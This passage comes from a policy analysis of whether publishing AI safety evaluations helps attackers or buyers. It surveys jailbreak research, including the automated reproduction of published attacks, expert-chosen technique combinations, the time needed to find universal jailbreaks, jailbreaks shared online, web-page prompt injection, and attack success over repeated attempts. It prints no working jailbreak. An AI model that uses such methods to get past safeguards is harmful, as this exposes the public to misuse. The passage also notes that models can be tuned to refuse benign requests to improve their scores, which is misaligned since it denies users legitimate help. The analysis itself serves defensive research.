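These results are now dated. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up in which teams of agents exploited vulnerabilities that nobody had published. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then found that two newer models had exceeded even the faster trend. If the 2024 experiment were repeated with GPT-6 Astra, which could break into AISI's simulated network, the description would probably make much less difference.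 But an attacker who has to use a weaker model, or whose requests Astra's safeguards block, may still depend heavily on what others publish.

### From a research paper to a working attack

Academic papers about jailbreaks usually describe a method, which a reader must then turn into a working program. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 2024 experiment, automated this step in *Jailbreak Foundry*. Their system uses commercial AI models to plan the program, write it and check it against the paper. They used it to reproduce 30 published attacks, 22 with code from the original researchers and eight with only the paper's text.

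The system took 28.2 minutes per attack on average and finished 82% of its runs within an hour. The team says that published attacks usually take weeks or months to reach test suites, because engineers have to add each one by hand. The reproduced attacks' average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the published average, although individual attacks came out as much as 16 points lower or 20 points higher.

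This weakens the distinction between methods and working attacks. The earlier invented figures assumed that hardly any low-skill attackers could use a method, which is wrong if anyone can give a paper to an AI agent and get a program back half an hour later.

The experiment has limits, though. The team chose papers that reported results on two common sets of harmful requests. They tested each reproduction under the paper's own conditions, including the same target model, so an attack that matches its published success rate against last year's model may fail against the current one. The experiment also measures only *u*, since it doesn't compare readers of a paper with people who never saw it. A research paper describes its attack in full, whereas the methods section of a system card may list only who attacked the model, with what access and for how long, which isn't enough for an agent to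 build a jailbreak.

The system takes the same half-hour when defenders use it. The team built it so that developers could test models against new attacks sooner, and a developer that uses it may block an attack before many people have tried it.

### What expertise adds to public techniques

Two people with the same public material may get very different results from it. FAR.AI, Gleave's organization, measured this in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biology or cybersecurity.

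| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert did 12 times better than chance per attack against Grok and 26 times better against Gemini. The techniques were the same, so the difference came from knowing which ones work and which combine well. A detailed write-up of that knowledge would presumably give beginners some of the advantage. It is hard to say how much, because only one expert took part and experience is hard to write down.

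The expert mostly made known weaknesses easier to exploit. Random and expert attacks succeeded in largely the same fields on the same models, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.93. The true numbers of jailbreaks may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because the automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes when checked against 600 human judgements. Timm and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone do harm.

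The expert's knowledge made no visible difference against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test left out adaptive attacks, in which a program keeps adjusting its input according to the model's replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) included them, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks, and most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working.

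The usual ranking of the three levels of detail is less clear for a well-protected model. A published input may stop working within days, while a description of how to search for new inputs remains useful. Timm and colleagues wrote their own versions of public jailbreaks because they expect exact copies to work less well once developers block the ones that circulate widely. Against such a model, a full account of the search method could help a skilled attacker more than a list of the inputs it found. A low-skill attacker would still prefer the list while it worked.

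The benefit to attackers of knowing about the safeguards themselves is harder to estimate. OpenAI's own red-teamers knew more about GPT-6 Astra's safeguards than the outside firms did and had more success, but the computing power behind their automated search may explain the difference just as well.

### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

Whether attackers would have a jailbreak anyway depends on how hard it is to find one without help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked on it. The second took over seven hours and required a new attack.

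The difference is about fortyfold. Better safeguards explain at least part of it, but the expert who broke the first model also had a ready-made attack, while the expert who broke the second did not. To measure how much time the public attack saved, we would need to know how long an expert would have taken to break the first model without it.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives approximate times for other comparisons.

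| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The same model, asked for other harmful content or for help with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". Testers get better with practice, and he says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have improved. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so these times measure how long an attack is delayed, not whether it is possible.

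More recent results support the same conclusion. Citing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, the security vendor Penligent reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. FAR.AI found none in the GPT-5.6 Sol model that OpenAI released. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI had by then blocked the attacks AISI reported and FAR.AI used simpler methods. They show that determined experts can still jailbreak a model that resists simple combinations of public techniques.

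The longer a jailbreak takes to find, the more people a published one helps. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and each gives up after a certain amount of effort. If finding a jailbreak takes 10 minutes, perhaps 900 of them succeed alone and publication helps the other 100. If it takes seven hours of expert work, perhaps only 20 succeed alone, so publication helps the other 980. In this example, better safeguards mean that publishing an equally effective jailbreak helps almost ten times as many attackers.

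Well-funded groups gain less because they can afford to hire an expert. Seven hours of work costs $350 at $50 an hour, the rate that Fang and colleagues assumed for a cybersecurity expert in 2024. These groups' difficulty is finding a skilled person who is willing to help. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts did, so most of the gain from a published attack would go to people with little skill.

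A developer with strong safeguards is also more likely to notice a public jailbreak and block it. If it blocks the jailbreak within a day, and only 50 of the 980 people have tried it by then, publication has helped 50 people instead of 980. The worst case is therefore a jailbreak that is hard to find and hard to block.

Old jailbreaks seem to carry over to new models less than they used to. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tested ones it already knew about on successive Anthropic models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, so the true count may be higher and the drop smaller. Even so, someone who had collected these old attacks would have had at least 11 that worked on Fable 5 the day it came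 out.

### Jailbreaks that circulate online

Laboratory tests show what attackers could do with published detail. Studies of online forums and chat logs are better evidence of what people have done, although most of the data are from 2023.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Five of them succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. An attack could therefore still work most of a year after it was posted publicly.

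An update to ChatGPT in November 2023 then cut the success rate to below 10% for about 71% of the jailbreaks. But the most effective ones still worked 48% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 86%. Publishing the exact wording had given attackers text they could adapt once the original began to fail.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly circulating jailbreaks change. They trained a detector on the first month of a dataset covering February to December 2023, then left it alone. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. That is a large relative increase, but the old detector still recognized more than nine in ten, so most new jailbreaks must have resembled earlier ones. When the team retrained a detector every week on its own labels, it missed only 0.3%. (Part of the dataset is simulated, with jailbreaks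 drawn from a voting website according to their popularity, and the attackers are assumed not to know about the detector.)

Many of these jailbreaks came from ordinary users. Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that shared them. Most did so only once, but 28 kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. These figures can't show what share of jailbreaks started in research papers, because the team looked mainly in places where users post.

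Other work suggests that researchers learned a good deal from users. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found tactics in users' attacks that nobody had systematically documented, and these attacks combined more tactics per request than several automated methods from research. Piet and colleagues excluded attacks that researchers produce with optimization programs because they judged them rarer, more expensive and dependent on expertise. They didn't test this judgement about what attackers use, and it applied to a period before AI agents could turn a paper into a working program in half an hour.

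Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) reached a similar view of users in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, which analyzed more than two million conversations. On measures such as vocabulary and predictability, jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations, and they didn't become more complex over time. Creo and colleagues warn that researchers could change this by publishing sophisticated attacks for laypeople to copy. The warning is reasonable, but their data don't test it.

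Their definition of a jailbreak also limits what the data can show. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic. This would include an exchange of crude jokes but leave out a polite, technical request for help with a weapon, which is the kind of misuse that matters most in deciding what to publish.

Attackers who hide instructions in web pages don't seem to use the best available methods either. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested instructions found on public web pages. These instructions worked in five of 800 trials on closed models (0.6%) and 50 of 1,200 trials on small models (4.2%). Gray Swan's automated attacker did far better against Claude Opus 4.5, although the tasks were different. Good methods may be slow to spread, or people who know them may avoid leaving attacks where a web crawler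 will collect them.

### Whether misuse can be traced to a publication

None of these studies traces an act of misuse to a published evaluation. Developers could do this more easily because they have the conversations from the accounts they close. They could compare the wording and dates of the inputs with those of published jailbreaks. If an attack first appears in the logs the day after it was published, in the same words, it very probably came from the publication or from someone who had read it. The link would be much weaker if the attacker only used a similar method.

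In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had stopped several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, which relays this, covers what the scientists may have been trying to do, but not how they learned to get the model's help or whether they needed a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found that models answer some malicious requests directly, so a scientist whose questions look like normal research might get a long way without a jailbreak. In that case, whether jailbreaks were published would have made no difference.

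Timm and colleagues cite misuse of AI models by lone attackers, terrorist groups and states as a reason to test safeguards. These cases show a real danger, but they count towards ΔA only if a publication made the misuse possible or easier.

Misuse reports are also incomplete. A developer can describe only the accounts it catches, and it might not catch someone who used a published jailbreak successfully. A person running an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no logs with the developer. Evidence in a report that an attacker's source was a published evaluation would be strong evidence of harm, but the lack of a named source would be only weak evidence that publication was harmless.

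### Whether scores help attackers choose a target

A score doesn't reveal an attack technique, but it might show an attacker which model to try. FAR.AI makes this argument about its own public ranking of models from least to most secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that if one model refuses people, they will probably try several others, so overall security depends on the weakest capable model within reach. This is plausible, but FAR.AI supports it with reasoning, not observations of attackers.

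The differences between models are large enough to matter. With FAR.AI's tools, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated minimum was over $14,000. An attacker without those tools would face different costs, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend.

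These figures allow a rough estimate of what the ranking is worth to an attacker. An attacker who has the same tools but doesn't know which of the four models is weak would try each random combination on all of them. The chance that a combination works on Grok or Gemini is about 8%, if the two are independent, so he would need about 12.5 combinations, or 50 tests, on average. If he knew that Grok was the weakest, he would need only 16 tests. The ranking therefore saves him 34 tests, which would cost roughly $125 at the price of testing Grok. A working jailbreak for one of the two strongest models could save him more than $14,000.

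The ranking would help him most if he would otherwise have given up after a few refusals. It may also be clearer than his other sources, since Davies observes that social media posts, company documents and academic papers give conflicting impressions of how easy jailbreaking is.

An attacker learns more from scores for separate fields. Grok's weakest field was cybersecurity, where FAR.AI put the cost of a jailbreak at $24. The finer the breakdown, the more precisely it shows where to attack. None of these studies measured what share of attackers can use a score, a figure that mattered a great deal in the earlier worked example.

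An attacker also wants a capable model, and he doesn't always have to accept stronger safeguards to get one. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). An attacker therefore can't use general capability scores to guess which model has weak safeguards, and a published safeguard score gives him information he lacked. Developers already advertise general capability scores, so repeating them in a safety evaluation adds little. Results on dangerous tasks are less widely advertised, and a report that one model can break into a whole network may help him decide which safeguards are worth the effort of defeating.

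Publishing a weak score could also reduce harm by embarrassing the developer into improving its safeguards. FAR.AI says defences already exist for every weakness it found. In its comparison of two versions of Grok, expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields. Both versions came out before the leaderboard, so the comparison can't show whether public rankings affect safeguards.

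The institute leaves the names of the models out of its comparisons of jailbreak times, which avoids helping attackers choose a target. But it also means that a company deciding which model to buy can't tell which one took 10 minutes to jailbreak and which took seven hours.

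## Document reviews, surveys and experiments: what buyers gain

Published safety details help a buyer only if they concern the model he is considering, he can interpret them, and they change what he buys or how he protects it. Researchers have counted and graded the published documents, so it is fairly clear what information buyers receive, but it is harder to observe how they use it.

### How much developers publish

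In October 2026, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, had released since 2021. According to The Indian Express, only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that a reader could match to that model. Nine models (1.1% of the total) had one by launch day, so the other 22 results came too late for the earliest buyers. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies may have tested some of them privately.

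SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive finding on a topic such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A general statement that the developer had tested its model did not count, and a result for the main model in a family did not count for the other sizes. The sample contained 741 product models and 116 research models.

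The firm warned readers not to rank the companies by these percentages. A developer that releases a model in ten sizes and tests only the largest scores 10%, while one that releases a single model and tests it scores 100%, although both have done the same amount of testing. The count also gives an obscure research model the same weight as one that millions of people use. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% can't show which country's companies publish more. The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That finding is more useful to buyers because it concerns the models they are most likely to consider.

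Missing results are hard to interpret. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the model card for DeepSeek's V3.2 mentions no safety tests before release, and that outsiders can't tell whether the company skipped the tests or withheld the results. DeepSeek says in a general document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but buyers can't link this to a particular version. Government-backed testing may fill part of the gap. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme in which Chinese companies register their models for testing and receive certificates. A certificate would help buyers most if it named the exact version tested and the tests it passed.

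Western developers also leave a lot out. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

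Some of the fall in the average comes from changes to the index. The researchers added new indicators, made several old ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, got 14 points each. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.

The index covers much more than safety tests. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and what happened to their models after release. A high score is therefore evidence of general openness. A buyer who chose IBM for its score of 95 would have chosen the most open developer, but would not know from the score whether its models resist attack.

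In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared how seven developers had reported tests for dangerous capabilities. This comparison is closer to what a safety-minded buyer needs.

| Developer and model | Length of main document (pages) | Pages on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | 122 | 36 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 | 16 |
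| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 | 0 |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 12.5 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No card found | 0 |

These models are old now, but the table shows that a buyer can infer little from a document's length about how well it covers safety testing. DeepSeek's report was longer than Google's but had nothing on safety evaluations. Anthropic's card was about four times as long as OpenAI's but had two pages on outside testing, while OpenAI's had five. Meta listed the kinds of cyberattack it had tested for but gave no numbers.

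The institute repeated the exercise that November with eight developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, and that it tested for biological but not chemical risks. Both facts help a reader judge what the results cover. If a developer changes a model after testing it, the results describe a different version from the one on sale.

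### Long documents that are hard to compare

Two developers can each publish detailed results and still give a buyer no way to compare their products. The cyber tests in the July 2025 comparison are an example. All three of the more open developers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

- Anthropic used 58 challenges of five kinds, another 39 from a public benchmark, and three simulated networks.
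- OpenAI used 100 challenges at three levels of difficulty and two scenarios on a simulated network.
- Google DeepMind used 29 tasks from its earlier work and 50 new challenges.

If one developer's model solves 60% of its hacking challenges and another developer's model solves 45% of a different set, the first model may be better at hacking, or its challenges may have been easier.

The same thing happens with safeguards. VentureBeat's table of results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 shows that single attack attempts in coding succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus and 89% of the time against GPT-5, a 19-fold difference. But the Opus figure comes from Gray Swan's automated attacker, while the GPT-5 figure comes from SPLX and NeuralTrust, which tested the model before OpenAI had patched it. VentureBeat also reports that the rate for GPT-5 fell below 1% within two weeks, at which point the same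 comparison would have made GPT-5 look much better than Opus.

Even "below 1%" may mean very different things to a buyer. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
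| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 86.6% |
| 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 99.99% |

An attacker with 100 attempts would usually fail if the success rate per attempt were 0.1%. At 1%, the attacker would usually succeed, about as often as Gray Swan's attacker did against Opus in 100 attempts. VentureBeat lists no published rate for GPT-5 at 100 attempts, so a buyer can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

The formula also fails to predict the published results for Opus. Starting from 4.7%, it gives 38.2% after ten attempts and 99.2% after a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63.0%. Evidently the attempts were not independent, or some tasks were harder to attack than others. Suppose 63% of the tasks can be broken with a 7.5% chance per attempt and the other 37% can't be broken at all. The rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts would then be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, very close to Gray Swan's results.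 Other explanations could fit three numbers just as well, but this one would matter a great deal to a buyer whose tasks were like the resistant 37%, because an attacker would gain nothing by continuing to try.

The results depend on the kind of task. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer with extra time to reason, Gray Swan's attacker never succeeded, even after 200 attempts. A business that wants an agent to fill in web forms and one that wants an agent to write code could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same card.

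The number of attempts that matters to a buyer also depends on the attacker. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that tries each of millions of users once with a government that tries thousands of variations on one target. A company that expects 1,000 separate attacks a month, each tried once, can use the single-attempt rate. At 4.7%, it should expect 47 successes a month. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary email, because the instructions that people actually hide in web pages work much less often than Gray Swan's. A company worried about one determined intruder needs the rate after many attempts.

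Buyers can compare models most easily when one tester runs the same attacks on all of them. On a Gray Swan benchmark for AI agents, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% against GPT-5.1. (VentureBeat also gives 4.7% as the result for coding, and it is unclear whether both figures come from the same test.) Developers can do something similar without a third party. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on August 27, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so buyers got a fair comparison that left out OpenAI's newest model.

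Developers also correct their cards. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.5 card's description of which part of a public reasoning benchmark it had used in training. The mistake did not invalidate the scores, which came from a separate set of questions, but a buyer who had copied the original description into a comparison would have been wrong about how the model was trained.

### Results before and after safeguards

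A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what it can do, or afterwards, to learn what users can get from it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either result alone can mislead. They reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that companies rarely tested both versions, used different methods, and often reported results too vaguely to be useful. The paper comes from FAR.AI, Gleave's organization, which would benefit if developers did more testing.

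A summary on FAR.AI's website, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, illustrates the argument with four models from that period. Because the team had no access to versions without safeguards, it measured the models' knowledge with harmless-looking multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. It then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

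| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A buyer needs both the knowledge scores and the compliance rates to tell these models apart. GPT-4o and o1 would look equally dangerous if he saw only their knowledge scores. If he saw only the compliance rates, he would group o1 with Claude and Gemini, although o1 could do more damage if somebody got past its safeguards.

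FAR.AI calls this a proof of concept, and it has fairly serious limits. Someone can answer questions about chemistry without being able to make a weapon, and the cut-offs between safer and more dangerous models were arbitrary. But the basic point still applies to newer models. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability with its cyber safeguards off, while SecureBio tested how well it refused biology requests with safeguards on. These results concern different dangers, so a reader can't use them to compare either danger with and without safeguards.

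Most company buyers need the result with safeguards on, since they will use the product that way. The result without safeguards matters more to a buyer who will host an open-weight model or who expects capable attackers. The two results together could help someone decide which safeguards are worth defeating, although neither contains an attack.

### How much a safety score proves

A buyer who can compare two scores still needs to know whether they measure anything he cares about. On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for building better safety evaluations. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company admitted that when it calls a model safer than the previous one, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Anthropic said existing tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that results can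 change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question.

Anthropic's main example is the refusal rate. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail a person in crisis who needed support. The company recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it agrees to harmful ones. Anthropic asks for the same two measurements in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme.

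Anthropic also warned against tests with only one question. People often get harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* links this problem to the spread of agents, which use tools and work through many steps. A buyer of a customer-service chatbot should therefore ask whether the published rate comes from single questions or whole conversations.

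The company's advice to report statistical uncertainty would help buyers immediately. Suppose one model fails 12 of 200 safety tests (6%) and another fails 20 of 200 (10%). If both were equally safe, a difference at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in seven, so a buyer who paid a lot more for the first model might not be getting a safer one.

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already said that many evaluations were limited as indicators of models' capabilities or safety. Outsiders make similar criticisms. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the benchmarks it covered scored safety only as pass or fail, which ignores how bad each failure is. It also notes that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen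 of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test.

The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain how their test results supported their conclusions. In the published results, the models often did well on tests of dangerous skills, but the companies concluded that the models were not too dangerous. If a model answers most of a set of virology questions correctly, a reader needs to know what score would have worried the developer, and why.

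These criticisms strengthen the case for publishing methods along with scores, because a score that buyers can't interpret may lead them to the wrong product, in which case ΔB is negative. Few buyers will check the methods themselves, but a consultant or journalist can do it for many of them at once.

### What buyers say and what they use

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has published survey results and usage data for open-weight models in a report that also promotes those models. The usage data record what people did, rather than what they say in surveys that they do.

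Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers who were adding AI features to applications. According to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and 50% used both. Of those using open models, 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap was larger at big companies, where the rates were 57% for open models and 73% for closed ones.

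Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports Mozilla's explanation that the gap comes mostly from operational tools and trust, and less from what the models can do. Trust could include worries about safety, so better safety documents might help get open models into production. The survey gives this only weak support. The problem that most separated developers who had abandoned open models from those who stayed was poor performance, followed by integration with existing systems and maintenance. This doesn't fit well with Mozilla's explanation, unless by performance developers meant speed rather than the quality of the answers.

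These were the six most used models in June 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Use is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

| Model | Developer | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 18.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 14.9 |
| Hy3 preview | Tencent | 14.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 14.3 |
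| Owl Alpha | Meituan | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.0 |

DeepSeek, Tencent and MiniMax are among the nine companies that SemiAnalysis reviewed, and their three models handled a total of 47.5 trillion tokens. Customers evidently use these companies' models heavily even though the companies publish few safety results. That doesn't prove customers ignored safety results, because these three models could be among the few that had them.

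Owl Alpha is a clearer case. The model was not known to be Meituan's LongCat-2.0 until June 30. For almost all of June, most of its users could not have looked up the developer's safety record, yet they sent it more text than they sent Claude Opus 4.7. Some were probably just trying it out and sent nothing confidential.

Price could also explain what people choose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the best closed one on capability, at 60% of the price. Some buyers may have read a worrying safety report and accepted the risk to save money, and OpenRouter's totals can't distinguish them from buyers who read nothing. The totals also count tokens rather than customers, so a few firms running coding agents all day could outweigh thousands of cautious ones. A bank or hospital with its own contract wouldn't appear in them.

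Mozilla describes one way organizations respond to a known risk. At least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services, and companies there have kept using Chinese open-weight models by banning the hosted service and running the models on their own machines. A count of companies that switched supplier would miss the benefit to those that kept a product but changed how they protected it. But these companies were responding to government restrictions and concerns about hosting, so the example doesn't show that anyone used a jailbreak rate.

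The earlier worked example assumed that a published score changes the choice of 5% of buyers. Neither the survey nor the usage data can confirm or refute that number. An experiment could estimate it by giving several hundred purchasing teams the same two products and prices and showing only half of them the attack success rates. If 40% of the teams without the rates and 45% of the teams with them chose the better-protected model, the score would have changed the choice of 5% of buyers. A third group could also see the methods, to test whether the extra detail made any difference.

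### Labels and grades in other markets

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between hypothetical internet-connected devices, such as cameras and televisions. Some of the devices carried a security label, and people were more likely to choose these. For two of the labels, they were willing to pay as much for security as for better functions.

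The participants spent no money, and the experiment showed them the label, which a shopper in a real store may never look for. Device labels are also much simpler than system cards, because they reduce many facts to a mark that people can understand at a glance. The experiment therefore supports publishing short, standard results, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone would read a description of the tests behind them. Businesses buying AI spend more than shoppers, can question the seller, and often employ someone who understands security, so they might make better use of detail.

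Restaurant inspections provide evidence from real choices. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants displayed in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers' spending began to respond to changes in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner and that customers moving to better restaurants did not fully explain the improvement.

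The health benefit in that result disappeared when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. A huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. Customers may still have paid attention to the grades, but a response from buyers doesn't guarantee less harm.

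Publishing a score can lead sellers to avoid work that might lower it, as happened with heart surgery. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery so that patients could choose better surgeons and hospitals. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that patients were better matched with hospitals, but also that providers avoided sicker patients who might raise their death rates. On balance, health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest.

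An AI developer could similarly improve its score by making the model refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request. A biologist with a harmless question would then be turned away, like the surgeon's patient. Publishing the refusal rate for harmless requests alongside the other figures would expose this. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that rate for biology.

Governments inspected the restaurants, and New York and Pennsylvania collected the death rates in a standard form. AI developers choose many of their own tests and can change a model soon after testing it. Buyers might therefore respond less to AI safety scores than diners did to hygiene grades, often with good reason.

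### Share prices after vulnerability announcements

Disclosure could discipline sellers even if few buyers read it, because investors may punish a company when they expect bad news to cost it money. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, tested this on 146 announcements about 18 software companies between January 1999 and May 2004. They wrote the vendor's cost as

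cost to vendor = cost of the patch + λ × users' losses

Here λ is the share of customers' losses that the vendor bears through lost sales or a damaged reputation. In the example of the protected period, that share was a quarter. λ is larger when customers are more willing to leave.

To isolate the effect of an announcement, Telang and Wattal estimated from the previous months how each company's shares usually moved with the Nasdaq. They then calculated the abnormal return, which is the actual change in the share price on the day of the announcement minus the change expected from the market's movement. For example, if a company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but this time rise only 0.57%, the abnormal return is −0.63%.

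That was also the average in the study, equivalent to a loss of $0.86 billion per announcement. The company's shares did worse than predicted in 64% of cases. Over the announcement day and the next ten, the estimate was −0.8%, but ordinary price movements made it too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The loss may therefore have lasted, or investors may have soon reversed it.

Investors reacted more strongly when customers had no patch to protect them. The average fall was 1.49% without a patch and 0.37% with one. (A table in the paper lists 24% of the announcements as having a patch, but the text gives almost 76%. The two averages combine to about −0.63% only if the text is right.) After accounting for other factors, the fall was 0.83 percentage points larger when there was no patch. It was also about 0.6 points larger for severe vulnerabilities than for others, although that estimate is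 less certain.

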